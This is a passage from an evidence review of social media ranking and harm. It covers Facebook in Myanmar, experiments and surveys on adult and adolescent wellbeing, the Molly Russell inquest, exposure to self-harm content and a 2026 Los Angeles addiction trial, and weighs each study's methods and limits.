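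Those findings concern what people posted and what Facebook failed to remove. Human rights campaigners have also argued that Facebook's ranking and recommendations actively spread the hatred, and that the company knew or should have known of the risk. They cite Pariser's 2011 book, a 2012 experiment in which Facebook altered the emotional content of 689,003 users' feeds, the company's 2015 study of political news, and the 2016 German presentation. They also quote a Facebook employee who wrote in August 2019 that recommendations and optimising for engagement were a significant part of why hate speech flourished on its platforms.

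This material is better evidence of what Facebook knew than of what its software did in Myanmar. The 2015 study found that ranking had only a small effect on ordinary American news, and the German figure concerned joining groups. Most of the internal documents were written after 2017. It is reasonable to infer that a ranker built on engagement gave hateful posts extra reach if they drew many comments and shares. But the amount of extra reach is unknown, because no published comparison shows how far the same posts would have spread in Myanmar in a chronological feed. Facebook's failure to remove calls for violence mattered regardless of that amount, since such posts could do harm however the feed was ordered.

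## Wellbeing of adult users

Most adults on Facebook in 2016 used it to read friends' news and look at holiday photographs. Researchers wanted to know whether this ordinary use made people less happy or less healthy. Later experiments measured the effect of leaving Facebook or Instagram much more reliably than anyone could at the time, but like the earlier studies, they tested the platform as a whole rather than its recommendations alone.

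### Kinds of wellbeing and sizes of effect

Verduyn, Ybarra and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Network Sites Enhance or Undermine Subjective Well-Being?*, divide wellbeing into how good or bad people feel from moment to moment and how satisfied they are with their lives. Mental health, which includes depression and anxiety, is usually measured separately. Any of the three can change without the others. A new parent may feel dreadful after a bad night and still be satisfied with life. A worse mood after twenty minutes of scrolling is therefore not evidence that Facebook causes depression.

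Studies use different scales, so researchers usually convert effects into standard deviations. Shakya and Christakis surveyed American Facebook users, whose life satisfaction averaged about 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with a standard deviation of about 1.6. An effect of 0.1 standard deviations is 0.16 points on this scale, the same average change as if 16 in every 100 people gave a score one point higher and the rest didn't change. If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 5.4 and 8.6, and an effect of this size would move someone from the middle of the population to the 54th percentile.

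Few people would notice such a change in themselves. But an average can hide a large effect on a minority. The result would be the same if one person in ten improved by a full standard deviation and nobody else changed.

### Facebook activity and health over three years

Shakya and Christakis improved on most earlier surveys by following some of the same people over time and by taking Facebook activity from participants' accounts instead of asking them to remember it. They used yearly surveys of a panel run by the polling company Gallup in 2013, 2014 and 2015. Between 9% and 13% of respondents to each survey let the researchers see their Facebook data, which gave a sample of 5,208 adults.

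Participants rated their physical and mental health from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent), as well as their life satisfaction. They named up to eight friends and said how close they felt to each. The researchers collected from Facebook the number of times each person had ever clicked "like", and the number of links they had clicked and status updates they had posted in the past 30 days.

To deal with reverse causation, the possibility that unhappy people simply use Facebook more, Shakya and Christakis took account of how people had felt at the start:

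wellbeing next year = a + b · Facebook activity this year + c · wellbeing this year + d · personal characteristics

The characteristics include age, sex, income, education and marital status, and b is the number of interest. Suppose two women of the same age and income both rate their mental health 3 in 2014, but one clicks far more links. If heavy clickers like her tend to rate theirs lower than the others do in 2015, a lower rating in 2014 can't be the reason.

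The table shows the difference in the following year's scores, in standard deviations, associated with one standard deviation more of each activity. The last row gives closeness to offline friends for comparison.

| | Physical health | Mental health | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes clicked | −0.05 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Links clicked | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.06 |
| Status updates | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.05 | −0.02 (not significant) |
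| Closeness to offline friends | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.06 | 0.03 (not significant) |

The declines in mental health were 5% to 8% of a standard deviation. Eight percent is about 0.06 points on the four-point scale, equivalent to 6 in every 100 people answering one step lower, for example "good" instead of "excellent". The associated difference in use is large. People clicked about 14 links a month on average, with a standard deviation of about 45, so someone one standard deviation above average clicked roughly four times as many links as the average user.

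Body mass index provides a check on the method. People who were more active on Facebook had a higher index in the same year, but their activity did not predict their index a year later after the researchers adjusted for its starting value. Heavier people therefore probably used Facebook more, rather than Facebook making them heavier. Facebook activity did predict mental health a year later after the same kind of adjustment, and the association remained when the researchers accounted for how many offline friends people had.

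The method can't rule out a third factor that affects both Facebook use and health. For example, someone whose marriage is starting to fail may spend more evenings on Facebook while still rating their mental health as "good", then rate it as "fair" a year later, after the divorce. In the model, this decline would count as an effect of Facebook use. The rating also comes from a single question with four possible answers, so people who give the same rating may be in quite different states, and those who are worse off may already be using Facebook more.

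The estimates are less precise than one would expect from a sample of 5,208, because most participants shared their data in only one year. The year-to-year results use 1,398 pairs of surveys, and the 95% confidence interval for the association with links clicked is roughly −0.14 to −0.02. This association was stronger a year later (−0.08) than within the same survey (−0.03), which is odd because adjusting for earlier mental health should weaken it. Chance or the smaller sample may explain the difference.

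### A week without Facebook

A randomised experiment largely avoids the problem of hidden causes such as a failing marriage. In autumn 2015, Morten Tromholt, a master's student at the University of Copenhagen, and a Danish think tank recruited 1,095 people through Facebook. They told a random half to stay off the site for a week and the rest to keep using it as normal. Tromholt published the results in 2016 as *The Facebook Experiment*.

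Life satisfaction among people who left Facebook rose from 7.56 to 8.12 on a scale from 1 to 10, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Facebook makes you #unhappy and #lonely*. Among those who stayed, it rose only from 7.67 to 7.75, The Local reported, so the group that left gained 0.48 points more. The share of that group who felt lonely fell from 25% to 16%, and the share who felt sad fell from 34% to 22%.

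Before-and-after figures like those for loneliness mean little without the same figures for a comparison group. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes an experiment in which people who gave up Instagram for a week became less depressed, but people who did not give it up improved by a similar amount.

The greater weakness of the Danish experiment is that participants knew its purpose. *Why you should not trust the Facebook experiment* points out that a Danish newspaper had told readers the researchers expected Facebook to harm wellbeing. Volunteers who hoped to feel better and knew what the researchers expected might well have reported feeling better even if leaving Facebook had done nothing. Neuroskeptic (2016) makes a similar objection in *If You Want to Be Happy, Quit Facebook?* and adds that a week is very short.

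Some people also dropped out after learning that they had to keep using Facebook, which could have biased the result in either direction. The benefit of quitting would look smaller if those most troubled by Facebook left, because the remaining users would look happier, and larger if disappointed volunteers stayed and gave gloomy answers.

Some participants also didn't follow the instructions. In the group that was supposed to leave, 87% said they had stayed away all week, while the others cut their use from an hour a day to 45 minutes. According to Mad in America, Tromholt argued that this made his estimates conservative. He was right about that problem, because the groups' use differed less than he had intended, but it is not known how much, if at all, this offsets the effect of the participants' expectations.

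Researchers can address expectations by asking a comparison group to give up something else. In an eight-day experiment with 338 young people, Walsh, Regan and colleagues (2024) had some participants restrict their social media use and others their water use.

### Active and passive use

*The Facebook Experiment* (2015), by the Happiness Research Institute, the think tank behind the Danish study, describes social media as a constant flow of other people's good news, against which users judge their own lives. If the harm comes from comparison, reading about a friend's promotion should be worse for users than talking to the friend. Verduyn and colleagues organised their review around this idea. They define active use as direct exchange with others, such as sending a message or posting a status update, and passive use as following other people's lives without contacting them, for example by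 scrolling through a feed.

The review concluded that passive use lowers wellbeing by provoking comparison and envy, while active use can raise it by making people feel connected. Verduyn and colleagues considered the evidence for the first claim stronger. Much of it came from surveys taken at a single time, which can't separate cause from effect. The same researchers had also run a laboratory experiment in which students felt worse after using Facebook passively for 10 minutes, but Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, doubt that such a short test is good evidence of long-term effects.

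For Facebook use in general, the review drew on the Danish experiment and a 2013 study by Ethan Kross and colleagues, who questioned people several times a day for two weeks. Participants felt worse after periods of heavier Facebook use, but feeling bad did not predict heavier use afterwards. Such frequent questioning shows the order of events better than a yearly survey can, though something else, such as a dull afternoon, could still have led to both the heavier use and the low mood.

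In a 2016 study, Moira Burke, a researcher at Facebook, and Robert Kraut of Carnegie Mellon University linked surveys of 1,910 Facebook users to server logs of their activity on the site. Wellbeing improved among people who received more messages and comments that close friends had written specifically for them. Receiving likes, or seeing posts that friends had written for a wide audience, was not associated with improved wellbeing. The participants had chosen to take part, and because the study was not an experiment, people whose lives were improving may also have been hearing more from their friends.

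Facebook adopted the distinction on 15 December 2017 in *Hard Questions: Is Spending Time on Social Media Bad for Us?*, a public statement by Burke and the company's research director, David Ginsberg. They accepted that people tend to feel worse after spending a lot of time reading without interacting, and linked active contact, especially with close friends, to better wellbeing. A month later, Zuckerberg used this reasoning to introduce "meaningful social interactions". The reasoning suited the company, because the remedy for any harm was to interact more on Facebook rather than leave it.

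The statement cited Shakya and Christakis among its evidence on passive use. It mentioned their findings on likes and links, but not their finding that status updates were also associated with worse mental health a year later. Posting an update is active use by Verduyn and colleagues' definition, so this finding contradicts the broad claim that active use is good for people.

Shakya and Christakis's study doesn't contradict Burke and Kraut's narrower claim, because it did not count messages or comments from close friends. It also did not measure scrolling. People who post a lot probably read a lot too, so all three of the study's counts may partly reflect total Facebook use.

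Later reviews have cast doubt on the simple distinction between active and passive use. In 2022, Patti Valkenburg, Irene van Driel and Ine Beyens examined 40 survey studies and found that most did not support the expected links between active use and wellbeing or between passive use and ill-being. The same year, Verduyn and two colleagues proposed a more detailed model that also includes what people post and read. Facebook's ranking change had rested on a much cruder idea. Promoting posts likely to draw comments does encourage active use, but a public argument with a stranger is very different from the personal messages that Burke and Kraut had linked to better wellbeing.

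### Longer and larger experiments

Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, kept people off Facebook for the four weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2018. This freed about an hour a day, and participants spent some of it watching television alone or seeing friends and family. They became "a little happier and more satisfied with their lives", the researchers wrote in LSE Business Review (2020). The benefit was about 25% to 40% of the usual effect of therapy, according to Newport in *Top Economists Study What Happens When You Stop Using Facebook*. When the experiment ended, participants wanted Facebook back but used it less than before.

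The joint project by academics and Meta on the 2020 election included a much larger deactivation experiment. For *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (2025), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27% of each group $150 to deactivate their accounts for six weeks. The others received $25 to deactivate for only the first week.

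This design avoided some of the Danish study's problems. All participants had joined a study about deactivation and had left the platform for a while, so expectations probably differed less between the groups. The company's records also showed who had stayed away. During the last five weeks, 15% to 20% of the deactivation groups used the platform on a typical day, compared with about 90% of the control groups.

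After the election, participants said how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed and anxious, on a five-point scale from "never" to "all of the time". The researchers combined the answers into an index of emotional state, which improved by 0.060 standard deviations for people who had left Facebook and by 0.041 for those who had left Instagram. Happiness improved most. In the Facebook group, the change in happiness was equivalent to about 5 people in every 100 answering "often" instead of "sometimes". The effect on anxiety was too small to distinguish from chance in either group.

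The average psychological treatment, such as a course of mindfulness, improves wellbeing by about 0.27 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook had about 22% of that effect, and leaving Instagram had about 15%. The Instagram result is also less certain, because it did not meet the researchers' standard of significance after they adjusted for the many outcomes in the project. They found a larger benefit of 0.111 standard deviations among women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram, but they had not planned this comparison.

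Seven earlier experiments in which people gave up social media for at least a week found an average effect of 0.11. The smallest and largest estimates, 0.02 and 0.47, both came from studies of about 150 people, in which chance has a large influence. The 2020 experiment was far more precise than any of these, and its results make a large average benefit from a few weeks away unlikely, at least for people like its participants, who were fewer than 1% of those invited. It can't show what would happen if everyone left at once, because the participants' friends were still on the platform.

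The researchers also calculated what they would have concluded from the same people's survey answers without the experiment. Comparing different people, or following the same people over time, produced estimates that were wrong in unpredictable directions and sometimes suggested the opposite effect. This is a serious problem for Shakya and Christakis, whose results depend on such methods. The similarity between their 5% to 8% and the experiment's 6% may well be a coincidence, because the first figure describes a difference in clicking or posting and the second describes the effect of leaving altogether.

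### Asking people to use less

Few people want to leave social media altogether, so a daily limit seems more practical. In 2018, Melissa Hunt and colleagues reported that students who limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to 10 minutes each a day became less lonely, and that those who had started out very depressed became less depressed. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, December 2026) describes four experiments in which Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University in Canada tried to repeat this result.

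The first three studies involved 644 people under 30 who used social media for nearly three hours a day on average. Each week, participants sent in screenshots of the usage time their iPhones had recorded. For three weeks, some used social media as usual while others tried to limit their main apps to 30 minutes a day. Some groups had extra instructions, such as interacting only with people they knew offline. None of the limits improved depression, anxiety, loneliness or mood compared with normal use.

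Few participants kept to the limits. Only 10% of the 346 people in the limited groups who provided later data stayed under 30 minutes for even one week, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026). In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit still exceeded it on all 21 days, and wellbeing again did not differ between the groups.

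The experiments are good evidence that asking young adults to cut back doesn't help them, but they provide little evidence of what would happen if they did cut back. In the first three, people with a limit reduced their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes a day. If going from 180 minutes a day to 30 improved wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations, and smaller cuts helped in proportion, a 20-minute cut would improve it by 0.013 standard deviations, which a study of a few hundred people could not detect.

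People do cut back under other conditions. In an experiment described by Brookings (2026), payments reduced social media use even after the payments ended. An app for setting limits also reduced use, and wellbeing improved modestly. PsyPost's *Limiting social media to one hour a day reduces loneliness* describes a trial with distressed participants. Those given a limit cut their use by half, or 78 minutes a day, and became less lonely.

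But even large cuts in social media use don't reliably improve wellbeing. Collis and Eggers found no effect on students' wellbeing when they limited use to 10 minutes a day for nine weeks, and another trial found none when people gave up social media for up to four weeks. Dolan cites a 2025 analysis of 32 randomised trials that found a modest average benefit, and other reviews that put the effect near zero. The benefit probably depends on who cuts back, what they had been doing online and what they do with the time.

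### Evidence on ranking itself

None of these experiments changed how a platform ranked posts. They also did not compare using recommender systems with not using them, because people who left one platform used others. Deactivating Facebook in 2020 reduced use of its app by 37 minutes a day, but total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before. Much of the freed time went to apps such as TikTok, YouTube and Twitter, which had their own recommenders. Participants could also keep using Facebook Messenger, so they still had access to private messages from friends, the kind of use with the best evidence of a benefit.

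A platform may harm mental health even without a ranked feed. Facebook reached American colleges one after another in 2004 and 2005, which let Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compare students who already had access with students who did not. They estimated that access worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. Facebook had no News Feed at the time, so ranking could not have caused this effect, though it may since have added to the harm or reduced it.

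In a 2012 experiment, Facebook changed the emotional content of users' feeds. People used slightly more positive language in their own posts when they saw a larger share of positive posts, and slightly more negative language when they saw a larger share of negative ones. The effects were tiny, at 0.001 to 0.02 standard deviations, according to a commentary from Canterbury Christ Church University. The words in a status update are also a poor measure of mood, since someone whose friends are reporting bad news may hold back a joke without feeling any sadder.

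Milli and colleagues' 2023 experiment on Twitter is the most direct comparison of ranked and chronological feeds. Readers felt more of every emotion, good and bad, in response to tweets from the ranked feed than to tweets from the chronological one. The researchers did not test whether these reactions to single tweets led to a worse day or lower satisfaction with life. Piccardi and colleagues' experiment on X suggests that such feelings may fade quickly, since its effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the time of the survey afterwards.

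A longer experiment could assign people to a ranked or a chronological feed and ask about their mood, life satisfaction and mental health months later. But Facebook users with a chronological feed in 2020 spent much less time on the platform, so if such users became happier, the cause could be either calmer posts or less time on Facebook.

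## Adolescents, compulsive use and self-harm content

The participants in the large experiments on leaving Facebook and Instagram were adults, but many parents and politicians worried most about teenagers. They feared that teenagers could not stop using their phones and that feeds were showing them material about self-harm. A platform could cause either problem without the other, and the evidence on each is quite different.

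### Long use, compulsive use and addiction

Compulsive use means using a platform more than one wants to and finding it hard to stop, even when it disrupts sleep, schoolwork or friendships. This differs from long use. A 15-year-old who watches clips for 40 minutes every night, having resolved each time to go to sleep, is using the app compulsively, while another who spends four hours editing a film with friends may have planned to do so.

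A diagnosis of addiction requires more than compulsive use. The World Health Organization recognises gaming disorder, for example, when someone loses control over gaming and it seriously damages their daily life, normally for at least a year. Neither its diagnostic manual nor the American Psychiatric Association's lists an equivalent disorder for social media, so compulsive use of social media is not in itself a recognised illness.

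A recommendation system could harm a teenager by encouraging long, habitual use or by selecting harmful content. A feed that ranks by predicted watch time might keep a 14-year-old up until two in the morning even if it shows only football clips, and a time limit would help with that. It would do little for a teenager who is already depressed, because five minutes of posts about self-harm might do damage.

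The 2020 experiment with chronological feeds suggests that ranking increases time on a platform, though people may have wanted to spend that time. In another experiment, paying people to cut back had a lasting effect, which is better evidence of habit. Neither experiment was about adolescents. The surveys that dominated the debate about teenagers measured how long or how often teenagers used screens, which is weak evidence about compulsive use.

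### American teenagers after 2010

*Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates Among U.S. Adolescents* (Twenge, Joiner and colleagues, 2018) linked worsening mental health to the spread of smartphones and social media. The paper first appeared online in November 2017. It used two national school surveys, with 506,820 participants in total, and official suicide records.

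In one survey, pupils rated how much they agreed with six statements, including one that life often seemed meaningless. The share of girls with high scores for depressive symptoms rose from 16.7% in 2010 to 26.4% in 2015. Among boys it rose only from 15.1% to 16.4%. Over the same period, the suicide rate at ages 13 to 18 rose from 5.4 to 7.0 per 100,000.

The other survey measured what the researchers called suicide-related outcomes. This category included pupils who had seriously considered suicide, made a plan or attempted it in the past year, and those who had felt so sad or hopeless for at least two weeks that they stopped some of their usual activities. The last condition makes the category much broader than its name suggests. About 36% of pupils met at least one of the four conditions in 2015.

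Among pupils who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day outside schoolwork, 48% had at least one of these outcomes, compared with 29% of those who used them for one hour. The devices included games consoles as well as phones and computers. The correlation between device use and these outcomes was 0.12. The correlation between social media use and depressive symptoms was 0.05. After adjustment for background, it was 0.06 among girls and indistinguishable from zero among boys. Exercise had a stronger association than either, at −0.22 with depressive symptoms.

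Twenge and colleagues also compared national trends year by year. Suicide rates rose with smartphone ownership, with a correlation of 0.97. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because any two things that rise steadily over a few years will correlate strongly. Unemployment and the stock market did not follow the same pattern, which counts against some rival explanations, but suicide rates also rose with income inequality.

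The researchers acknowledged that they could not be certain of the cause, since depression may lead teenagers to spend more time on screens. To argue that social media affects mood rather than the reverse, they relied on studies of adults, including the Danish experiment and Shakya and Christakis's survey. Their data end in 2015, the year before Instagram introduced its ranked feed, so that change cannot explain the rise, though Facebook was already ranking posts throughout the period.

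### English teenagers and moderate use

Przybylski and Weinstein (2017), in *A Large-Scale Test of the Goldilocks Hypothesis*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion from a survey of 120,115 English 15-year-olds. They expected moderate screen use to be harmless or even helpful, because teenagers who spent very little time on screens might miss out on contact with friends. The teenagers answered 14 questions about their happiness and how well they were coping. Total scores could range from 14 to 70, and the average was 47.5, with a standard deviation of 9.55.

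To allow wellbeing to rise and then fall with use, the researchers fitted a curve:

wellbeing = a + b · h + c · h²

Here h is hours of use per day. If b is positive and c is negative, the curve peaks at h = −b/(2c). For weekday smartphone use, b was 0.23 and c was −0.06 after adjustment for sex, ethnicity and local deprivation, so the curve peaks at about 1.9 hours. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 1 hour 57 minutes.

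| Activity | Weekday peak | Weekend peak | Change in score per extra hour beyond the weekday peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 1 h 40 min | 3 h 35 min | −0.60 |
| Smartphones | 1 h 57 min | 4 h 10 min | −0.53 |
| Films and television | 3 h 41 min | 4 h 50 min | −0.90 |
| Computers | 4 h 17 min | 4 h 39 min | −0.89 |

Below the peak, more screen time was associated with equal or slightly higher wellbeing, except for weekend smartphone use, where it was associated with slightly lower wellbeing. Above the peak, wellbeing declined gently. A teenager who used a smartphone for five hours on a weekday would score about 1.6 points, or 0.17 standard deviations, lower than one whose use was at the peak. The differences associated with eating breakfast regularly (0.54) and sleeping regularly (0.58) were about three times as large.

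The rise at low levels of use may not reflect any benefit from screens. A 15-year-old who never uses a phone may have few friends to message, or parents who can't afford one. The survey measured each teenager only once, so it can't distinguish these explanations from an effect of the phone, or show that heavy use caused the decline.

The two studies found more similar patterns than their conclusions suggest. In Twenge and colleagues' data, the risk also began to rise at around two hours a day. The dispute was mainly about whether the association was large enough to matter and whether screens had caused it.

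### How the same surveys support both sides

Someone analysing a large survey has to choose which questions to use as measures of wellbeing and technology use, and what to adjust for. Five measures of wellbeing, four of technology use and a choice of whether to adjust for family background give 40 possible analyses, some of which may show an association that others do not.

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (2019) analysed three sets of surveys covering 355,358 people. It used specification curve analysis, which runs all the reasonable combinations of analytical choices and examines the whole range of results. More technology use went with lower wellbeing, but it explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing between adolescents, a correlation of about 0.06. Orben and Przybylski thought this was probably too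 small to justify a change in policy. The Oxford Internet Institute publicised the result in *Technology use explains at most 0.4% of adolescent wellbeing, new study finds* (2019), which compared the association with those for everyday things such as eating potatoes.

Twenge objected in later papers that the share of variation explained makes an association look trivial. With the survey that Przybylski and Weinstein had used, Twenge and a colleague found that heavy smartphone users were twice as likely as light users to have low wellbeing. Both descriptions can be accurate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 teenagers are heavy users, and 20 of them are depressed, compared with 90 of the other 900:

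| | Depressed | Not depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 20 | 80 |
| Other users | 90 | 810 |

In the example, heavy users are twice as likely to be depressed, at 20% compared with 10%. The correlation between heavy use and depression is only about 0.10, and its square, the share of variation explained, is about 0.9%. Most of the depressed teenagers are not heavy users, and 80% of heavy users are not depressed. If heavy use caused the whole difference, ending it would prevent 10 of the 110 cases of depression, which a health minister might well consider worthwhile.

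Twenge's other main objection was that Orben and Przybylski had combined social media with television and other screens. Twenge and colleagues reran the analysis for separate activities and reported a stronger association for social media, especially among girls. The objection is reasonable, because an average over several activities can hide a harmful one. But looking at more subgroups also makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance.

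The estimated harm also depends on which factors researchers adjust for, however many participants they have. If a feed keeps a girl awake and the lack of sleep makes her depressed, adjusting for sleep removes part of the harm that the researchers want to measure. If an unhappy home makes her both depressed and keen to escape into her phone, failing to adjust for it exaggerates the harm.

Twenge is right that a small share of explained variation can still matter to many people, but Orben and Przybylski are also right that screen time is a poor guide to how any particular teenager is doing. Neither side's surveys establish what screens caused. In the 2020 deactivation experiment, survey comparisons of the adult participants produced misleading estimates, which is a reason to be cautious about surveys of teenagers too. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that the 2019 study measured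 how long young people used screens, not what they looked at. An hour of homework would therefore count the same as an hour of posts about self-harm.

### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a London schoolgirl, died by suicide on 21 November 2017, aged 14. The inquest into her death, which ended on 30 September 2022, examined what platforms had shown her. Unlike the surveys from 2017, the inquest covered a period when Instagram was already using its ranked feed.

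The coroner, Andrew Walker, set out his findings in a *Regulation 28 Report to Prevent Future Deaths*. Molly had seemed to be flourishing at school but had become depressed, and this had worsened into a depressive illness. She had seen images, videos and text about self-harm and suicide. According to Walker, the platforms' algorithms sometimes led to "binge periods" of material, some of it selected without her requesting it. Some posts romanticised self-harm, and others discouraged her from talking to people who might have helped.

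Walker concluded that she had died while "suffering from depression and the negative effects of on-line content". He judged that the material had probably contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way".

In her last six months, Molly saved, shared or liked 16,300 posts on Instagram, and 2,100 of them concerned depression, self-harm or suicide, according to The National's *Social media firms told to find moral compass after teen's inquest* (2022). That is about 13%, or 11 to 12 posts a day. The figure counts posts she responded to and doesn't measure how many the ranker chose for her, since she could have found some through searches or accounts she followed. Pinterest's role in recommending such material is clearer, because it emailed her under headings such as "10 depression pins you might like".

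*Molly's Inquest*, a daily account by the Molly Rose Foundation, reports that a Pinterest executive admitted the site had not been safe when Molly used it. By contrast, Meta's head of health and wellbeing, Elizabeth Lagone, said it was safe for people to express themselves and that such posts were often a cry for help. She also denied that Instagram had treated children as "guinea pigs" when it introduced its new ranking system in 2016. Her point about expression is a fair argument against deleting every post by someone in distress, but a much weaker defence of software that collects such posts and shows them to a depressed child.

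The inquest established that platforms supplied this material to a vulnerable girl without her requesting it, and it heard a child psychiatrist's opinion that the material had put her at risk. As a single case, it could not show how often this happens to other children, or what would have happened to Molly with a different feed. Inquests in England do not decide civil or criminal liability, and Walker's finding that the material contributed more than minimally to Molly's death does not mean it was the main cause.

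In his report, he asked the government to consider separate platforms for adults and children, age checks, an independent regulator and a review of how algorithms supply content. Parliament passed the Online Safety Act the following year.

### How pupils come across self-harm content

A large survey can show how common such exposure is, but not how it affects people. In *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, Bear, Soneson and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from pupils aged 11 to 18 at 49 schools and colleges, mainly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Most took part in February and March 2025. Of the 28,797 who answered the question about self-harm content, 34.5% had come across it online in the past month. The figure was 42% for girls and 24% for boys. More than half of those exposed had seen it only once or twice.

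The survey then asked how they had come across it, and pupils could choose more than one answer:

| Route | Share of exposed pupils |
|---|---|
| Appeared in a feed or as a suggestion | 66.2% |
| Embedded in unrelated content | 23.5% |
| Other | 15.1% |
| Accidental encounter, such as a misleading link | 12.1% |
| Shared by someone | 8.1% |
| Searched for it | 7.5% |

Feeds were clearly the most common route, and about 23% of all pupils who answered had seen such content this way. But the option also covers a friend's post in a chronological feed, so the 66.2% does not measure the effect of ranking. Like Facebook's 64% figure for extremist groups, it also lacks a baseline, which here would be the share of other content that teenagers see through their feeds.

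Pupils who had encountered the content only by searching for it saw it more often than those who had never searched for it or received it from someone. In the first group, 30% had seen it just once or twice, compared with 59% in the second. Bear and colleagues suggest that a search may lead the software to show more of the same, but repeated searching could also explain the pattern.

Pupils who had seen self-harm content were more anxious, depressed and lonely on average than those who had not, however they said they had come across it. The survey can't show whether the content made them feel worse, whether depressed pupils noticed or attracted more of it, or both. It also had no questions about what the posts contained. In an earlier round of the survey, about two-thirds of pupils who had searched for such content gave reasons that could be positive, such as finding support.

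*Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* reports a survey in which nearly all participants had a history of self-harm. About 35% said that seeing or sharing self-harm content worsened their mood, and fewer than 2% said it improved it. For 53%, the effect depended on how they felt at the time. If the harm falls mainly on people who are already distressed, a study of the average teenager could easily miss it. But these findings rely on participants' own accounts of cause and effect, and the participants are not typical of teenagers.

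The problem seems to have continued under the new law. In June 2026, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens' exposure to harmful content?* (2026) reported that 34% of 13- to 17-year-olds had seen high-risk content about suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorders in the previous week, and that exposure had barely changed. The charity campaigns for stricter regulation. The government has since announced that it will ban social media for under-16s in 2027, according to the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026). A ban would remove their access to the whole platform, so its results could not show whether safer recommendations would have been enough.

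### The Los Angeles trial

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects companies from liability for what their users post, which makes it difficult to sue a platform over the content it shows. Lawyers for young people have therefore mainly argued that the companies designed their products to be hard to stop using.

A test case against Meta and YouTube opened in Los Angeles in January 2026. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley or KGM, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. The plaintiff's lawyers focused on features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

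The companies rejected the word "addiction", and YouTube also argued that it was a video service, not a social media platform. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, told the court that problematic use was different from clinical addiction. This distinction is sound, since the standard diagnostic manuals do not list an addiction to social media, but it does not rule out harm. A girl who can't stop scrolling at night may lose sleep and do badly at school even if she has no diagnosis.

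In March, the jury found that both companies were negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies' requests for a new trial in early June. Both filed notices of appeal in July, with their detailed arguments to follow.

Like the inquest, the verdict concerns one person. Jurors who heard weeks of evidence believed the platforms' design had harmed her, but that does not show how many other users the design has harmed. The verdict could still influence thousands of similar lawsuits.

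The verdict also does not separate the recommender's effects from those of other design features. Autoplay, for example, would probably hold far fewer viewers if it picked videos at random instead of ones they are likely to watch. During the trial, the companies' lawyers repeatedly asked whether the case was straying into content that Section 230 protects. Ranking is the hardest feature to place under that law, because it is part of the product's design and also determines which users' posts a teenager sees.
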